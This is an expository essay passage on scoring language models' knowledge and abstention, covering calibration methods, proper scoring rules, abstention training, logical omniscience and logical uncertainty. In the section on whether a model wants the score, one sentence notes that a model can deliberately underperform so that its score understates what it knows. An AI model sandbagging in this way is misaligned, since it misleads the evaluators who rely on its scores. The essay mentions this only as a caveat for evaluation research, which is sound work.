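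That signal only weakly reflects what the model knows. When Gemma answered a third of the questions, 59% of its answers were right, and when it answered 93% of them, 54% were right. GPT-4o's abstentions were hardly more selective. It was right on 63.7% of the questions when it had no option to abstain. When it was given that option and a prompt urging caution, it abstained on 56.6% of the questions and was right on 69.1% of the rest. If its best answer to each question was the same in both conditions, about 60% of the answers it withheld were right. Counting these abstentions as ignorance would therefore have badly underestimated what GPT-4o knew.

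Most of these models are far behind the best models of late 2026. The four frontier models in the case study by Kalai and colleagues did abstain more as the threshold rose. AA-Omniscience covers newer models but never varies the stated stakes, so it cannot show whether those models would respond to a change in stakes.

### Ways to obtain a credence from a model

If a model's decisions don't reveal its credence, an examiner can try to measure it directly, most simply by asking the model how likely its answer is to be right. Stated confidence is usually too high. In the study by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam averaged 91%, and the average gap between its stated confidence and how often it was right was 84 points.

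Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, had 12 models rate seven aspects of their own performance from 1 to 10 after each answer, on 38 kinds of task. For most models, ratings of effort or ability predicted errors better than confidence did. Effort was the best predictor on tasks that required reasoning, while ability and confidence were better on tasks that required recall. On a reasoning question such as "Is 8,051 prime?", a report of great effort may therefore be a better warning of a mistake than a report of 70% confidence.

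A second method uses the probability that a language model computes for each possible next word. For a multiple-choice question, the examiner can read the probability of the chosen option's number. The raw values tend to be too extreme. Kumaran and colleagues had to divide the scores behind GPT-4o's probabilities by 4.1 before the probabilities matched how often it was right. The method also works badly for models that reason in writing before they answer, because the written reasoning already contains the answer and the model then gives it a probability close to 1.

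P(True), which Saurav Kadavath and colleagues introduced in 2022, avoids this problem by making the answer itself the subject of a question. The examiner shows the model a question with a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and compares the scores that the model gives to those two words. If z is the score for "True" minus the score for "False", then

P(True) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

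A difference of 2 gives 88%. The resulting probability is rarely calibrated either, so researchers fit a correction on questions with known answers. Terven and colleagues replace the difference z with αz + β and choose α and β to match the observed frequencies. With α = 0.5 and β = −1, for example, the 88% would become 50%. For Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA, the correction lowered the average Brier penalty from 0.314 to 0.189. But the chance that a random right answer gets a higher score than a random wrong one stayed at 78%, because the correction doesn't change the order of the answers.

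An examiner can also ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. Terven and colleagues describe a method by Farquhar and colleagues that groups answers with the same meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups. Suppose a model answers a question about a date ten times, giving one year seven times, a second year twice and a third year once. The entropy is about 1.16 bits, compared with 0 if all ten answers agree. This method does not require the model's probabilities or its stated confidence. It detects arbitrary guesses, such as three different birthdays for the same person, but not a falsehood that the model repeats every time.

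These methods measure partly different things, so they differ in more than how noisy they are. Kumaran and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.3–0.4 between stated confidence and confidence based on word probabilities. Stated confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, but each measure helped to predict abstentions that the other missed. A model may therefore have no single credence to measure, and a score based on one of these measures depends on both the model and the method.

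### Applying the threshold outside the model

An examiner who has a calibrated probability for each answer can apply the threshold instead of leaving that to the model. The examiner collects a best guess for every question and withholds those whose probability is t or less, so coverage cannot increase as t rises. Moon did this with recalibrated P(True) and compared the results with the models' own decisions when the prompt included the "I abstain" line. The gains below are in points per question relative to always abstaining, when an abstention earns t and a right answer earns 1.

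| t | Coverage, model decides | Coverage, outside threshold | Gain, model decides | Gain, outside threshold | Gain, perfect selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 7% | 46% | 0.025 | 0.092 | 0.237 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.119 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 4% | −0.005 | 0.001 | 0.047 |

At t = 0.5 the outside threshold was clearly better. With it, the models answered nearly half the questions and got 71% of those right, so they could answer many more questions correctly than their 7% coverage suggested. At higher thresholds the difference was tiny, and both methods were far from perfect selection. When Moon compared them at equal coverage, P(True) was not clearly better for choosing which questions to answer, so most of its gain at t = 0.5 probably came from answering more questions.

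The correction also depends on the questions used to fit it. Moon fitted it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, where a given P(True) score evidently meant a lower chance of being right. At t = 0.75, the outside threshold then answered 29% of the questions and scored below always abstaining. Fitting on PopQA and applying the result to TriviaQA made the threshold too cautious, which did less harm. Collecting labelled answers for the new questions solves the problem. For OLMo 3, about 200 labels were enough to beat the baseline at t = 0.75, while 100 were not. However, having to mark a large sample of answers first makes the method less convenient for an examiner.

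An outside threshold on uncorrected confidence helps less. Wang and colleagues applied one to the confidence their ten models stated on Humanity's Last Exam. At penalties of 10 or more, it raised every model's score, but all ten still scored below zero. GPT-5-nano came closest to zero, probably because its stated confidence averaged only 51%, so the threshold withheld almost all its answers.

Terven and colleagues tried to improve the confidence estimate itself. They left the answering model, Qwen3-14B, unchanged and used 8,000 marked examples to train a copy to recognise which of the original's answers were right. On new TriviaQA questions, at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, coverage rose from 20% with recalibrated P(True) to 31%, while the share of given answers that were wrong fell from 23% to 14.5%. The new scores also ranked a random right answer above a random wrong one 85% of the time,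 up from 78%, an improvement that recalibration alone could not have produced.

On a second set of questions, NQ-Open, this selector did better than P(True) on average but still scored slightly below always abstaining. Part of the shortfall came from marking errors. A program had compared answers with a list of accepted wordings, and a review of 150 responses from both datasets found that 40 it had marked wrong were right. Correcting these errors brought the NQ-Open score closer to zero, but not above it.

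### Training models on proper scores

Developers can also build a scoring rule into training. Reasoning models learn by reinforcement: the model tries a problem, a program rewards a right answer with 1 point and a wrong one with 0, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. This is the ordinary exam again, with its incentive to guess. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q after each answer and subtracted the Brier penalty from the reward. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

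p − [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (q − p)².

This is highest when q = p, where it equals p², which increases with p. The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating the real chance that it is right.

The scoring rule for confidence has to suit the reward for right answers. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving absurd answers with 0% confidence. The logarithmic rule causes the same problem even when a right answer earns a point. If a model has probability p of being right and reports it honestly, its expected reward is p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is negative for any p below about 65%. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0, so a model that is 60% sure of its answer would do better to give one it knows is false. Damani and colleagues prove that bounded proper rules avoid this problem if a right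 answer earns enough.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| With the Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The figures in the first row are what a model would get by claiming 100% confidence every time. Adding the penalty almost eliminated the miscalibration and hardly affected accuracy. On six other datasets, the calibration error was 0.40 before training, 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.21 with the penalty.

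The improvement is mostly in calibration. A model that was right 62.1% of the time and always stated 62.1% confidence would have a Brier penalty of 0.235, not much worse than the 0.21 in the table. The trained model's stated confidence reflects how often it is right overall, but only modestly distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones.

Researchers have since modified the reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning, and *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) replaces the Brier reward with one based on entropy.

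### Training models to abstain

Teaching a model to decide whether to answer or abstain has proved harder. Terven and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B by reinforcement learning, stating a threshold t and giving 1 − t points for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know". Early in the work, a similar reward led to much better scores than one that counted only right answers. But later changes intended to make the model follow the stated threshold had no consistent effect.

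One reason is that, in this kind of training, the model gives several replies to a question, and each counts as good or bad relative to the others. Suppose a model gives eight answers, two right and six wrong. Each right answer scores 0.35 at t = 0.65 and 0.15 at t = 0.85, while each wrong answer scores −0.65 and −0.85. The difference between right and wrong is 1 point at both thresholds, so the model learns nothing about the threshold from these answers. It can learn about the threshold only when some of the eight replies are abstentions.

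The opposite extreme, always abstaining, is worse. If a model is right 40% of the time and t is 0.75, an average answer earns −0.35, so abstaining scores better than answering until the model learns which of its answers are likely to be right. Training may push it to abstain on everything before then. Once all eight replies are abstentions, they all earn 0, so training no longer pushes the model to answer. A model that always abstains scores 0 whatever it knows. Moon cites a 2026 paper by Che and colleagues that reports a collapse into always abstaining.

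Moon trained OLMo 3 by imitation instead of reinforcement, using examples that answered or abstained correctly at thresholds (t) of 0.5 and 0.9, according to the model's own recalibrated P(True). The trained model answered 31% of questions at t = 0.5, but only 17% at the more lenient t = 0.3, which it had not seen in training, and at most 1% at 0.75 and above. Adding the request "Keep your reply to a few words" raised the share it answered at t = 0.75 from 1% to over 90%. Training on four thresholds made the share fall steadily as t rose, but the same request still undid the abstentions, so the model had learned to respond to a particular prompt more than to abstain according to what it knew.

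The same training on Qwen2.5-7B, however, gave a positive score at the unseen threshold of 0.75. Moon cites work by Mohamadi and colleagues in which models that were each trained for a single penalty did better at high penalties than applying an outside threshold did. Such a model is useful to a developer who knows the penalty for errors in advance, but an examiner who wants to vary the penalty cannot use it.

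### Scoring the whole distribution

Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, proposes to score all the probabilities that a model gives to the options of a question, including "I don't know". If c is the probability of the right option, w the total for the wrong ones and d the probability of "I don't know", the distributional correctness score is

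(c − w)(1 − d).

Burns also allows different weights for c and w. Suppose two models both assign 40% probability to the right option. One puts 59% on wrong options and 1% on "I don't know", and scores −0.19. The other puts 21% on wrong options and 39% on "I don't know", and scores 0.12. Both models get the same accuracy, and the same score under any rule that depends only on the probability of the right answer.

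The score is deliberately not proper. Burns argues that exam questions, unlike the weather, have fixed answers, so it makes no sense to ask a model how often each option is right. This argument seems weak, because an agent can be unsure of a fixed fact, and calibration over many such facts is easy to check.

If an agent's most likely answer has credence p, and the agent puts a total of s on the options other than "I don't know", its expected score is at most (2p − 1)s², which it reaches by putting all of s on that answer. The agent therefore maximizes its expected score by claiming certainty when p is above 50% and putting everything on "I don't know" when p is below 50%. For example, an agent that is 60% sure of one of two options expects 0.04 points for an honest report and 0.20 for claiming certainty. Used as an incentive, the score gives the agent the usual choice between answering and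 abstaining, with a penalty of 1 for an error.

This matters less when an examiner reads the probabilities of a model that has never trained on the score. Burns tested six models this way, with up to 8 billion parameters, on 12 benchmarks. On half of the benchmarks, all six models had negative scores. The best score was 0.19, on a test where the same model had an accuracy of 68%. But the number of answer options affects these scores. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the options and gives nothing to "I don't know" scores −0.5 with four options and 0 with two. None of the two-option tests, such as COPA and PIQA, was among the six with only negative scores, so comparisons between benchmarks partly reflect their format.

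### The assumption that a model wants the score

Every scoring rule depends on the respondent wanting points. A student's marks have consequences, and a monkey gets food, but points announced in a prompt change nothing for a language model. The model acts on them only as far as its training has taught it to follow such instructions, which may be why one line about the reply's format affected Moon's models so much more than the stakes did. A model can also deliberately underperform, in which case its score understates what it knows.

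## Facts an agent knows and facts it could derive

An agent that says "I don't know" about 8,051 could still work out the answer, but it couldn't work out the stranger's birthday. Logicians have struggled with cases like the first since the 1960s because their standard theory of knowledge implies that an agent already knows everything it could work out.

### Why the standard theory makes everyone omniscient

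The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka proposed the theory in 1962. It uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. An agent's information rules out some of these worlds and leaves others open, and the agent knows a statement if it is true in every open world. For a reader who has never met the stranger, each of the 365 possible birthdays is the right one in some open world, so the reader doesn't know the date.

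Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, list two consequences of this definition, each of which has a short proof.

1. Suppose the agent knows A and also knows that if A is true, B is true. Both statements hold in every open world. Any world where both hold is a world where B holds, so B is true in every open world and the agent knows B.
2. Suppose A is a truth of logic. It holds in all possible worlds, and therefore in the open ones, so the agent knows A.

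Applying the first result repeatedly shows that the agent knows the conclusion of any proof that starts from what it knows, however long the proof is. The theory therefore assumes logical omniscience, the idealisation that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows.

The equation 83 × 97 = 8,051 holds in every possible world, so anyone who knows arithmetic counts as knowing the factors of 8,051 before doing any division. By the same argument, they count as knowing the factors of numbers hundreds of digits long, even though much encryption relies on nobody finding those factors.

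*Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* (Halpern and Pucella, 2005) notes that both results hold whichever worlds we leave open for the agent. One way to avoid them is to add impossible worlds, where the laws of logic or arithmetic fail. A world in which 8,051 is prime can then be open for a reader who hasn't done the division. But if we allow every impossible world, an agent could believe "A and B" without believing A, as *An Algorithmic Impossible-Worlds Model of Belief and Knowledge* (Soysal, 2023) points out. The theory would then fit any agent.

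The original theory is still useful for some purposes, such as analysing networks of computers, as Halpern, Moses and Vardi explain in *Algorithmic Knowledge* (1994). An engineer works out what each machine's information implies, without assuming that the machine could answer a question about it. An examiner, however, has only the agent's answers as evidence.

### Implicit and explicit belief

Levesque (1984), in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, proposed two notions of belief. An agent's implicit beliefs are everything that follows from its information, so logical omniscience describes them correctly. Its explicit beliefs are the ones it actually holds, and they need a weaker logic. In Levesque's logic, a computer can quickly check whether one explicit belief implies another, at least for statements in a certain standard form. Every belief the logic derives does follow, but the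 logic misses some others that also follow.

The two notions roughly match the difference between facts an agent knows and facts it could derive. Two cases will help compare this account with later ones.

- **The hint.** A reader has made the quick checks on 8,051 and stopped. If someone said "compare it with 90 squared", the reader would see that 8,051 is 90² − 7² and find the factors.
- **The umbrella.** Jane saw Jack come in with a wet umbrella, and she knows that wet umbrellas mean rain. She was busy with a phone call and never put the two together, so she is about to go out without an umbrella.

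The second case adapts an example from Parikh's *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?* (2007). In the possible-worlds theory, the reader already knows the factors and Jane already knows that it is raining. Levesque's distinction does better, because both conclusions can be implicit without being explicit. But it puts the two cases in the same category, even though the reader has to do arithmetic and Jane only has to remember something.

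### A procedure that replies "Yes", "No" or "?"

Halpern, Moses and Vardi split an agent's state into local data, such as what it has observed, and a local algorithm, which it uses to compute what it knows. The algorithm takes a statement and the local data and returns "Yes", "No" or "?". The agent has algorithmic knowledge of the statement if the algorithm returns "Yes".

The other two replies need care. "No" means that the agent does not know the statement to be true. It doesn't mean that the statement is false. "?" means that the agent cannot work out whether it knows. An "I don't know" in an exam can therefore stand for either. Asked whether the stranger was born on 4 March, a reader can tell that nothing they know settles it, and their procedure can return "No". Given the statement "8,051 is not prime", the reader who stopped after the quick checks can only return "?". (In *Dealing With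 Logical Omniscience*, Halpern and Pucella informally explain "No" as meaning that the agent can compute that the statement is false, but their formal definitions still fit the 1994 reading.)

The procedure has to be part of the agent's state, because otherwise everyone would have one that works. For any single statement, either a procedure that always returns "Yes" or one that always returns "No" is right, and anybody can run both. But an agent has an answer only if it knows which one to use. Separating the procedure from the data also distinguishes knowing how from knowing that. In blackjack, an expert who counts cards has more data than a novice and a better procedure for using them. The line isn't always clear, since a secret key for decoding messages could count as data or as part of the decoding procedure.

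Nothing so far stops the procedure from being wrong. A procedure is sound if its definite replies are always correct:

- it returns "Yes" only if the statement is true in every world the agent's information leaves open;
- it returns "No" only if the statement is false in at least one of those worlds.

If a procedure is sound, whatever the agent explicitly knows is true and is also implicit knowledge. Without soundness, a "Yes" expresses a belief that may be false, like Carla's five confident mistakes. But a procedure that always returns "?" is sound, just as an agent that always abstains makes no errors, so Halpern and colleagues also define a complete procedure as one that never returns "?". If a procedure is both sound and complete, explicit and implicit knowledge coincide and the agent is logically omniscient again. Halpern and colleagues suggest that an agent is more expert the less often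 its procedure returns "?". This makes sense only for sound procedures, because a procedure that always returns "Yes" also never returns "?".

A "?" implies only that the agent does not explicitly know the statement. A sound procedure may return it whether the agent's information settles the matter, as it does for 8,051, or not, as with the birthday. A sound "No" is more informative, because it means that the agent's information does not imply the statement. A sound procedure can never return "No" to "8,051 is not prime", because that statement follows from the reader's knowledge of arithmetic. An examiner would therefore learn more from an agent that could reliably distinguish "nothing I know settles this" from "I haven't worked it out" than from one that only said "I don't know". But the examiner cannot rely on the agent's word alone, because an agent can be mistaken about what its own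 knowledge implies.

Both test cases fit this account. The hint adds to the reader's data, and the reply changes from "?" to "Yes". Jane's procedure can return "Yes" to each premise and "?" to the conclusion, since the definition allows any pattern of replies. For the same reason, the account describes Jane's failure but doesn't explain it. It would also allow an agent that returns "Yes" to "A and B" but "?" to A.

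### Rules of deduction and procedures that err

Pucella's *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge* narrows the choice of procedures to deduction with a fixed set of rules. The agent explicitly knows whatever it can derive from its observations using these rules, and new observations never remove explicit knowledge.

Pucella's main example is an eavesdropper who intercepts coded messages. This is like having a letter in a locked box and the key to that box in a second locked box. The eavesdropper knows implicitly that they have the letter, but not explicitly, because their rules can't get it out. Once they get the key to the second box, they can apply the same rule twice, first to get the other key and then to get the letter.

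This resembles the hint, except that the key is new information, while the remark about 90² is not new information to anyone who knows arithmetic. The account fails in the umbrella case. If "a wet umbrella means rain" is among Jane's rules, she counts as explicitly knowing that it is raining, because the account includes everything she could derive from her rules in any number of steps. It can describe an agent that lacks a rule, but not one that has the rule and never applies it.

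In *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge*, Halpern and Pucella allow procedures that use chance and sometimes err. They call a procedure (α, β)-reliable for a statement if it returns "Yes" with probability at least α when the statement is true and at most β when it is false. Their example is Michael Rabin's test for prime numbers, published in 1980. To test a number n, it picks a random number below n and does a quick calculation with it. If n is prime, the test always returns "Yes". If n is not prime, the test returns "No" for at least half of the possible picks. The test is therefore (1, ½)-reliable.

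A "No" from this test proves that n is composite. A "Yes" is only evidence that n is prime, and Halpern and Pucella measure its weight as at least α/(α + β), which is two thirds here. They stress that this weight isn't the probability that n is prime, which also depends on how likely that was before the test. For a number like 8,051 that has passed the quick checks, one "Yes" raises the chance of being prime from 40% to at least 57%, and ten independent ones raise it to more than 99.8%. Only two of the 8,050 possible picks fail to show that 8,051 is composite, so a single run almost certainly will. The test doesn't find a factor, so an agent can know that 8,051 is composite without knowing that it is 83 × 97.

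We can also use probabilities to treat the two cases as matters of degree. Suppose a reader picks one of the 24 primes below 90 at random and divides 8,051 by it. The reader picks 83, which is a factor, one time in 24 and otherwise gives up. This procedure never wrongly reports a factor, but it seldom finds one, and giving up is almost no evidence that the number is prime. The hint raises the chance of success from 1 in 24 to near certainty. Similarly, Jane might think of Jack's umbrella on three days out of ten. An examiner who asks her once would see either knowledge or ignorance, depending on the day.

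### What an agent can work out in time

Halpern and colleagues' procedures must finish within one round, but the modeller decides how long a round is. If the round is long enough, any patient person who can do division has explicit knowledge of the factors of 8,051. To separate known facts from derivable ones, we need an effort budget, a limit on the time, steps or computation an agent may use before it must reply.

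Duc argues in *Why explicit knowledge is not enough* that an agent's actions depend on both what it knows now and what it can infer before it has to act. A chess player, for example, has limited time to work out the next move. Duc therefore replaces "the agent knows A" with "if asked about A, the agent can reliably derive the answer within n units of time". When n = 0, this describes what the agent already knows.

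The word "reliably" excludes luck. A reader who happens to try 83 first finds the factors of 8,051 in one division, but can't count on doing so. If each division takes ten seconds, a reader who tries the primes in order can reliably find the factors in just under four minutes. A reader who always looks first for a difference of two squares needs only a few seconds, because that method succeeds here at the first attempt. So n depends on both the methods an agent has and how it chooses among them.

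In these terms, the hint reduces n from minutes to seconds. The umbrella case is harder to classify. If Jane would reliably remember Jack when asked about the weather, she can derive the answer within a few seconds. But nobody asks, and she gets wet. Duc's statements describe what an agent can do in reply to a question, so they are useful to an examiner but do not predict what the agent does unprompted.

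*Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents* (Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque, 2015) measures effort in steps of reasoning instead of time. A statement is at level k if confirming it takes at most k nested distinctions between cases. Suppose an agent has learned that today is a Monday or a holiday, and that the museum is closed if today is a Monday or a holiday. At level 0 it does not conclude that the museum is closed. At level 1 it first supposes that today is Monday, then that it is not, and reaches the conclusion both times. Most people would see this at once, so the levels are not a good guide to what humans find hard. The logic also combines a simple fact with a simple rule at level 0, so Jane would need no effort to conclude that it is raining.

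Soysal uses a time budget to define knowledge itself. An agent knows a statement if it would correctly answer "yes" within a few seconds, though the exact threshold depends on the context. In Soysal's example, Ola has never thought about the number 19,822 but can immediately say that adding 2 gives 19,824, so it seems right to say that she already knew this. Ola may also know that her school has 6,299 students without knowing whether that number is prime. Soysal's definition is close to the earlier definition of a known fact. It also avoids Duc's assumption that agents can eventually prove every theorem of their logic, since Ola may know a theorem just because a reliable teacher told her.

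A time limit keeps an agent from counting as omniscient, because the time needed for each step of reasoning adds up. With a threshold of five seconds, an agent that needs one second per step knows the conclusion of a three-step argument but not of a thirty-step one. It can also know A and know B without knowing "A and B", if it needs four seconds to recall each. Soysal explains, following an argument by Bjerring and Skipper, that omniscience returns if an agent instead knows whatever follows from its knowledge by one obvious step. The agent would then know the result of each step in turn, and so the conclusion of any proof made up of obvious steps, however long.

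### Information that is available for one question and not another

Other philosophers think the main problem is access to information. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, imagine two people trying to complete a six-letter English word that ends in "MT". One writes "dreamt" and the other leaves the puzzle blank. Yet both know the word, can spell it, and would say yes if asked whether "dreamt" is an English word ending in "MT". The second person can access the information when answering that question but not when looking at the blanks.

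Elga and Rayo describe such a person with an access table. Each row pairs a situation, such as "working on the puzzle with the word 'dreamt' in mind", with the probabilities that guide the person's choices in that situation. Each row is consistent, but the rows can differ from one another. A logically competent person can make each obvious inference in some row, namely one in which they are attending to the sentences involved. No single row has to contain all of these inferences, so competence does not require omniscience. For example, the logician Gottlob Frege understood his own system, but did not see that it contained a contradiction until Bertrand Russell wrote to him and pointed out the inference that revealed it.

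The theory also covers reasoning. In an example from Elga and Rayo, Dr Watson considers a bet on a complicated sentence about the weather. The sentence is equivalent to saying that it is sunny, that it is windy, and that it is not both, but its wording hides the contradiction. Watson at first thinks the sentence might be true. He then attends to one part after another, and each step makes a small piece of logical information available in every row of his table. By the end he gives the sentence a probability of zero and declines the bet.

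Fragmentation fits the umbrella case better than any of the earlier accounts. Jane has the memory of Jack when someone mentions him, but not when she decides what to take. *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* by Fagin and Halpern had already formalized this idea by treating an agent as a society of minds, each with its own cluster of beliefs. If one cluster contains "Jack's umbrella is wet" and another contains "a wet umbrella means rain", the conclusion need not appear in either.

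Schwarz (2026), in *Logical omniscience*, agrees that the problem is access rather than ignorance, but finds fragmentation too crude. Schwarz describes making a chess move that allows checkmate in two. A friend could explain the mistake using only facts the player already knew, such as where the bishop can go and what each reply leads to. A typical person can combine two or three such facts but not seven or eight, and the fragmentation models Schwarz knows of do not explain why. Impossible worlds do not help either, because it is hard to say what the world in which the move was safe would be like. Schwarz thinks a better theory would describe how agents retrieve information in the form a task needs, but doubts that there is a simple one.

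I don't think access can replace inference altogether. The reader who stopped at the quick checks remembers how to divide and needs only about four more minutes of work. Extra time would be enough for that reader, without any new cue, but it might not help the person staring at the crossword. A cue can help both. "Is 8,051 equal to 83 × 97?" takes one multiplication, and "Is 'dreamt' a word?" takes no search. But these questions contain the answers to the harder ones, so answering them correctly doesn't show that the agent could have found those answers alone.

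### Meno's slave

Plato's dialogue *Meno* raises the question of whether questioning someone reveals knowledge or creates it. Socrates shows a slave boy a square with side 2 and asks for the side of a square with twice the area. The boy first says 4, which gives an area of 16 instead of 8, then 3, which gives 9, and then admits that he does not know. Socrates suggests the diagonal of the original square. It cuts that square into two triangles of area 2, and the square built on the diagonal contains four of them, so its area is 8. The boy agrees, and Socrates concludes that the boy had the answer in him all along.

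Parikh points out that if the boy already had the belief, he did not need a deduction, yet Socrates got him to express it only by leading him through one. In Parikh's own account, an agent's belief state can change in three ways: the agent witnesses an event, hears a sentence or makes a deduction. Deduction needs no outside input, but it still gives the agent a new belief. At the start, the boy's beliefs were incomplete because he did not accept everything that followed from them, and incoherent because he denied something that did.

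With a penalty of 1 for errors, the boy would have scored −1 at the start, 0 when he admitted ignorance and 1 at the end. Socrates's questions therefore added to the boy's explicit knowledge, even though everything he needed to draw the conclusion may have been implicit in what he knew at the start. But Socrates also mentioned the diagonal, which was a large hint. The boy showed that he could follow a derivation with that hint, but we don't know whether he would have found the diagonal himself with more time.

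The boy's first answers also show that an agent does not always abstain on a fact it could derive but hasn't. Parikh cites a puzzle from Daniel Kahneman's Nobel lecture, in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but 47 of 93 students at Princeton and 164 of 293 at the University of Michigan answered wrongly. Most people first think of 10 cents, and many evidently did not check it. They could easily have worked out the right answer, but an examiner would have recorded a false belief instead of an "I don't know".

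Even a simple question can prompt an agent to look for the answer. Parikh notes that when someone asks whether we know the time, we usually look at our watch and say yes rather than say no. An agent searches its memory first, and how much further it goes depends on its habits, mood and energy. A right answer therefore shows that the agent knows the fact now. An examiner needs a reason to think the agent had no time to work out the answer before concluding that it already knew the fact when asked.

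## Scoring beliefs about facts that could be worked out

An agent's score does not depend on whether it could have worked out the answer. Suppose the reader who has ruled out 2, 3 and 5 as factors of 8,051 also rules out 7. About 49% of numbers of this size that are not divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7 are prime, so the reader reports a 50% chance that 8,051 is prime. Someone else reports a 50% chance of heads before a coin toss. Both lose 0.25 points under the Brier rule and score −0.69 under the logarithmic rule, whatever the answers turn out to be. They get the same scores even though the reader could have become certain with at most twenty more divisions, and no amount of thought would have helped predict the coin toss.

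*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes empirical from logical uncertainty with the example of a computer whose output someone doesn't know. The uncertainty is empirical if the person knows the program but not its input, which was set by a hidden coin toss. If the program instead computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, and the person hasn't had time to work that out, the uncertainty is logical.

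### How a credence changes with work alone

Yuan (2016) points out in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* that, before any checks, a reasonable credence that a large number N is prime is about 1/ln N, which is 11% for 8,051. The table shows the results for a reader who tries the primes in order as divisors. The last column gives the average Brier penalty if the reader does the same work on every number of about this size.

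| Work done so far | Credence that 8,051 is prime | Brier penalty for 8,051 | Average penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 11% | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 2, 3 and 5 ruled out | 42% | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Every prime up to 79 ruled out | 97% | 0.94 | 0.004 |
| Every prime below 90 tried, or a factor found | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Every step is sound and improves the score on average. But on this question, a reader who stops after 22 divisions scores far worse than one who does none, because nearly all numbers with no factor found by then are prime and 8,051 is an exception. A score on one mathematical question is therefore poor evidence of how well the agent reasoned.

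Mathematicians also hold credences about much harder statements, such as Yuan's example of the Riemann hypothesis. Once someone proves or refutes such a statement, an examiner can score the old credences the same way as old weather forecasts.

### Why incoherent credences lose points

Credences are coherent if they obey the laws of probability. An agent that gives 60% to a statement and 60% to its negation is incoherent, because the two should add up to 100%. Exactly one of them is true, so the agent's Brier penalties are 0.4² = 0.16 for the true one and 0.6² = 0.36 for the false one, a total of 0.52. If the agent had given 50% to each, its total would have been 0.50 whichever is true, so it could have reduced its penalty without learning anything about the answer.

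De Finetti proved a general version of this result for the quadratic rule in 1974. The two-statement case can be proved with a graph that has the credence in a statement on one axis and the credence in its negation on the other. The perfect report is (1, 0) if the statement is true and (0, 1) if it is false. The coherent reports are the points on the line between these two, and a report's total Brier penalty is its squared distance from the perfect report. The nearest point on the line to (0.6, 0.6) is (0.5, 0.5), at a squared distance of 0.02. By Pythagoras's theorem, moving there reduces the penalty by exactly 0.02 whether the statement is true or false.

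Predd, Seiringer and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved the same for every continuous, strictly proper rule and any finite list of events:

- for every incoherent set of credences, some coherent set has a lower penalty in every possible case;
- no coherent set has a rival that does at least as well in every possible case.

A coherent set of probabilities dominates an incoherent one if it scores better whatever the truth turns out to be. Under the logarithmic rule, for example, an agent who gives 60% to an event and 60% to its negation scores a total of −1.43, against −1.39 for 50% and 50%, whether or not the event happens. Pruss's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* notes a recent extension of domination results to rules that don't simply add up a separate score for each event.

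Predd and colleagues also give an example with two events, where the narrower event can't happen without the wider one. A forecaster who gives 95% to the narrower event and 55% to the wider one is incoherent, and scores worse in every case than one who gives them 60% and 90%.

| What happens | Penalty for 95% and 55% | Penalty for 60% and 90% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both events | 0.205 | 0.17 |
| Only the wider event | 1.105 | 0.37 |
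| Neither | 1.205 | 1.17 |

An examiner can use this result without an answer key, since asking about a statement and later about its negation is enough to reveal that an agent gives 60% to both. But a coherent agent doesn't necessarily know the answer. An agent that gives 90% to a false statement and 10% to its true negation is coherent, yet its penalty is 1.62, about three times that of the incoherent agent.

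### Why the argument demands omniscience

The dominance argument compares credences in every possible case. There are two cases for a coin toss but only one for whether 8,051 is prime, as in the possible-worlds theory of knowledge. In the drawing, the line of coherent reports shrinks to the single point where "8,051 is prime" has a credence of 0. The reader's 50% is therefore incoherent in the same sense as 60% and 60%, and a report of 0% dominates it.

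Garrabrant and colleagues reach the same conclusion from a law of probability. If A implies B, an agent must give B at least as much probability as A. Since 1 + 1 = 2 implies every other truth of arithmetic, a coherent agent must be as sure that 8,051 is composite as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. Betting arguments support the same conclusion. If the reader pays 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if 8,051 is prime, a bookmaker who has done the division is certain to keep the money.

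The two kinds of incoherence have different remedies. An agent that notices it has 60% credence in each of two incompatible statements can correct this at once, without knowing which statement is true. The reader with 50% credence in the arithmetical claim can see that the right credence is either 0 or 1, but becoming coherent requires doing the arithmetic to find out which.

### Weaker demands on limited agents

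The statistician Leonard Savage asked in 1967 how a theory of probability could allow someone to learn just by thinking or computing. Ian Hacking answered the same year that the relevant possibilities are those the person hasn't yet ruled out, even if they are logically impossible. For a reader who has tried dividing 8,051 only by primes up to 7, "8,051 is prime" is still a possibility, so a credence of 50% is permissible. Once the reader tries 83 and finds that it divides 8,051, that possibility is ruled out and the credence must drop to 0. Daniel Garber developed the idea in 1983, and Robbie Williams later applied it to the dominance argument in the related case of someone who is unsure which logic is correct.

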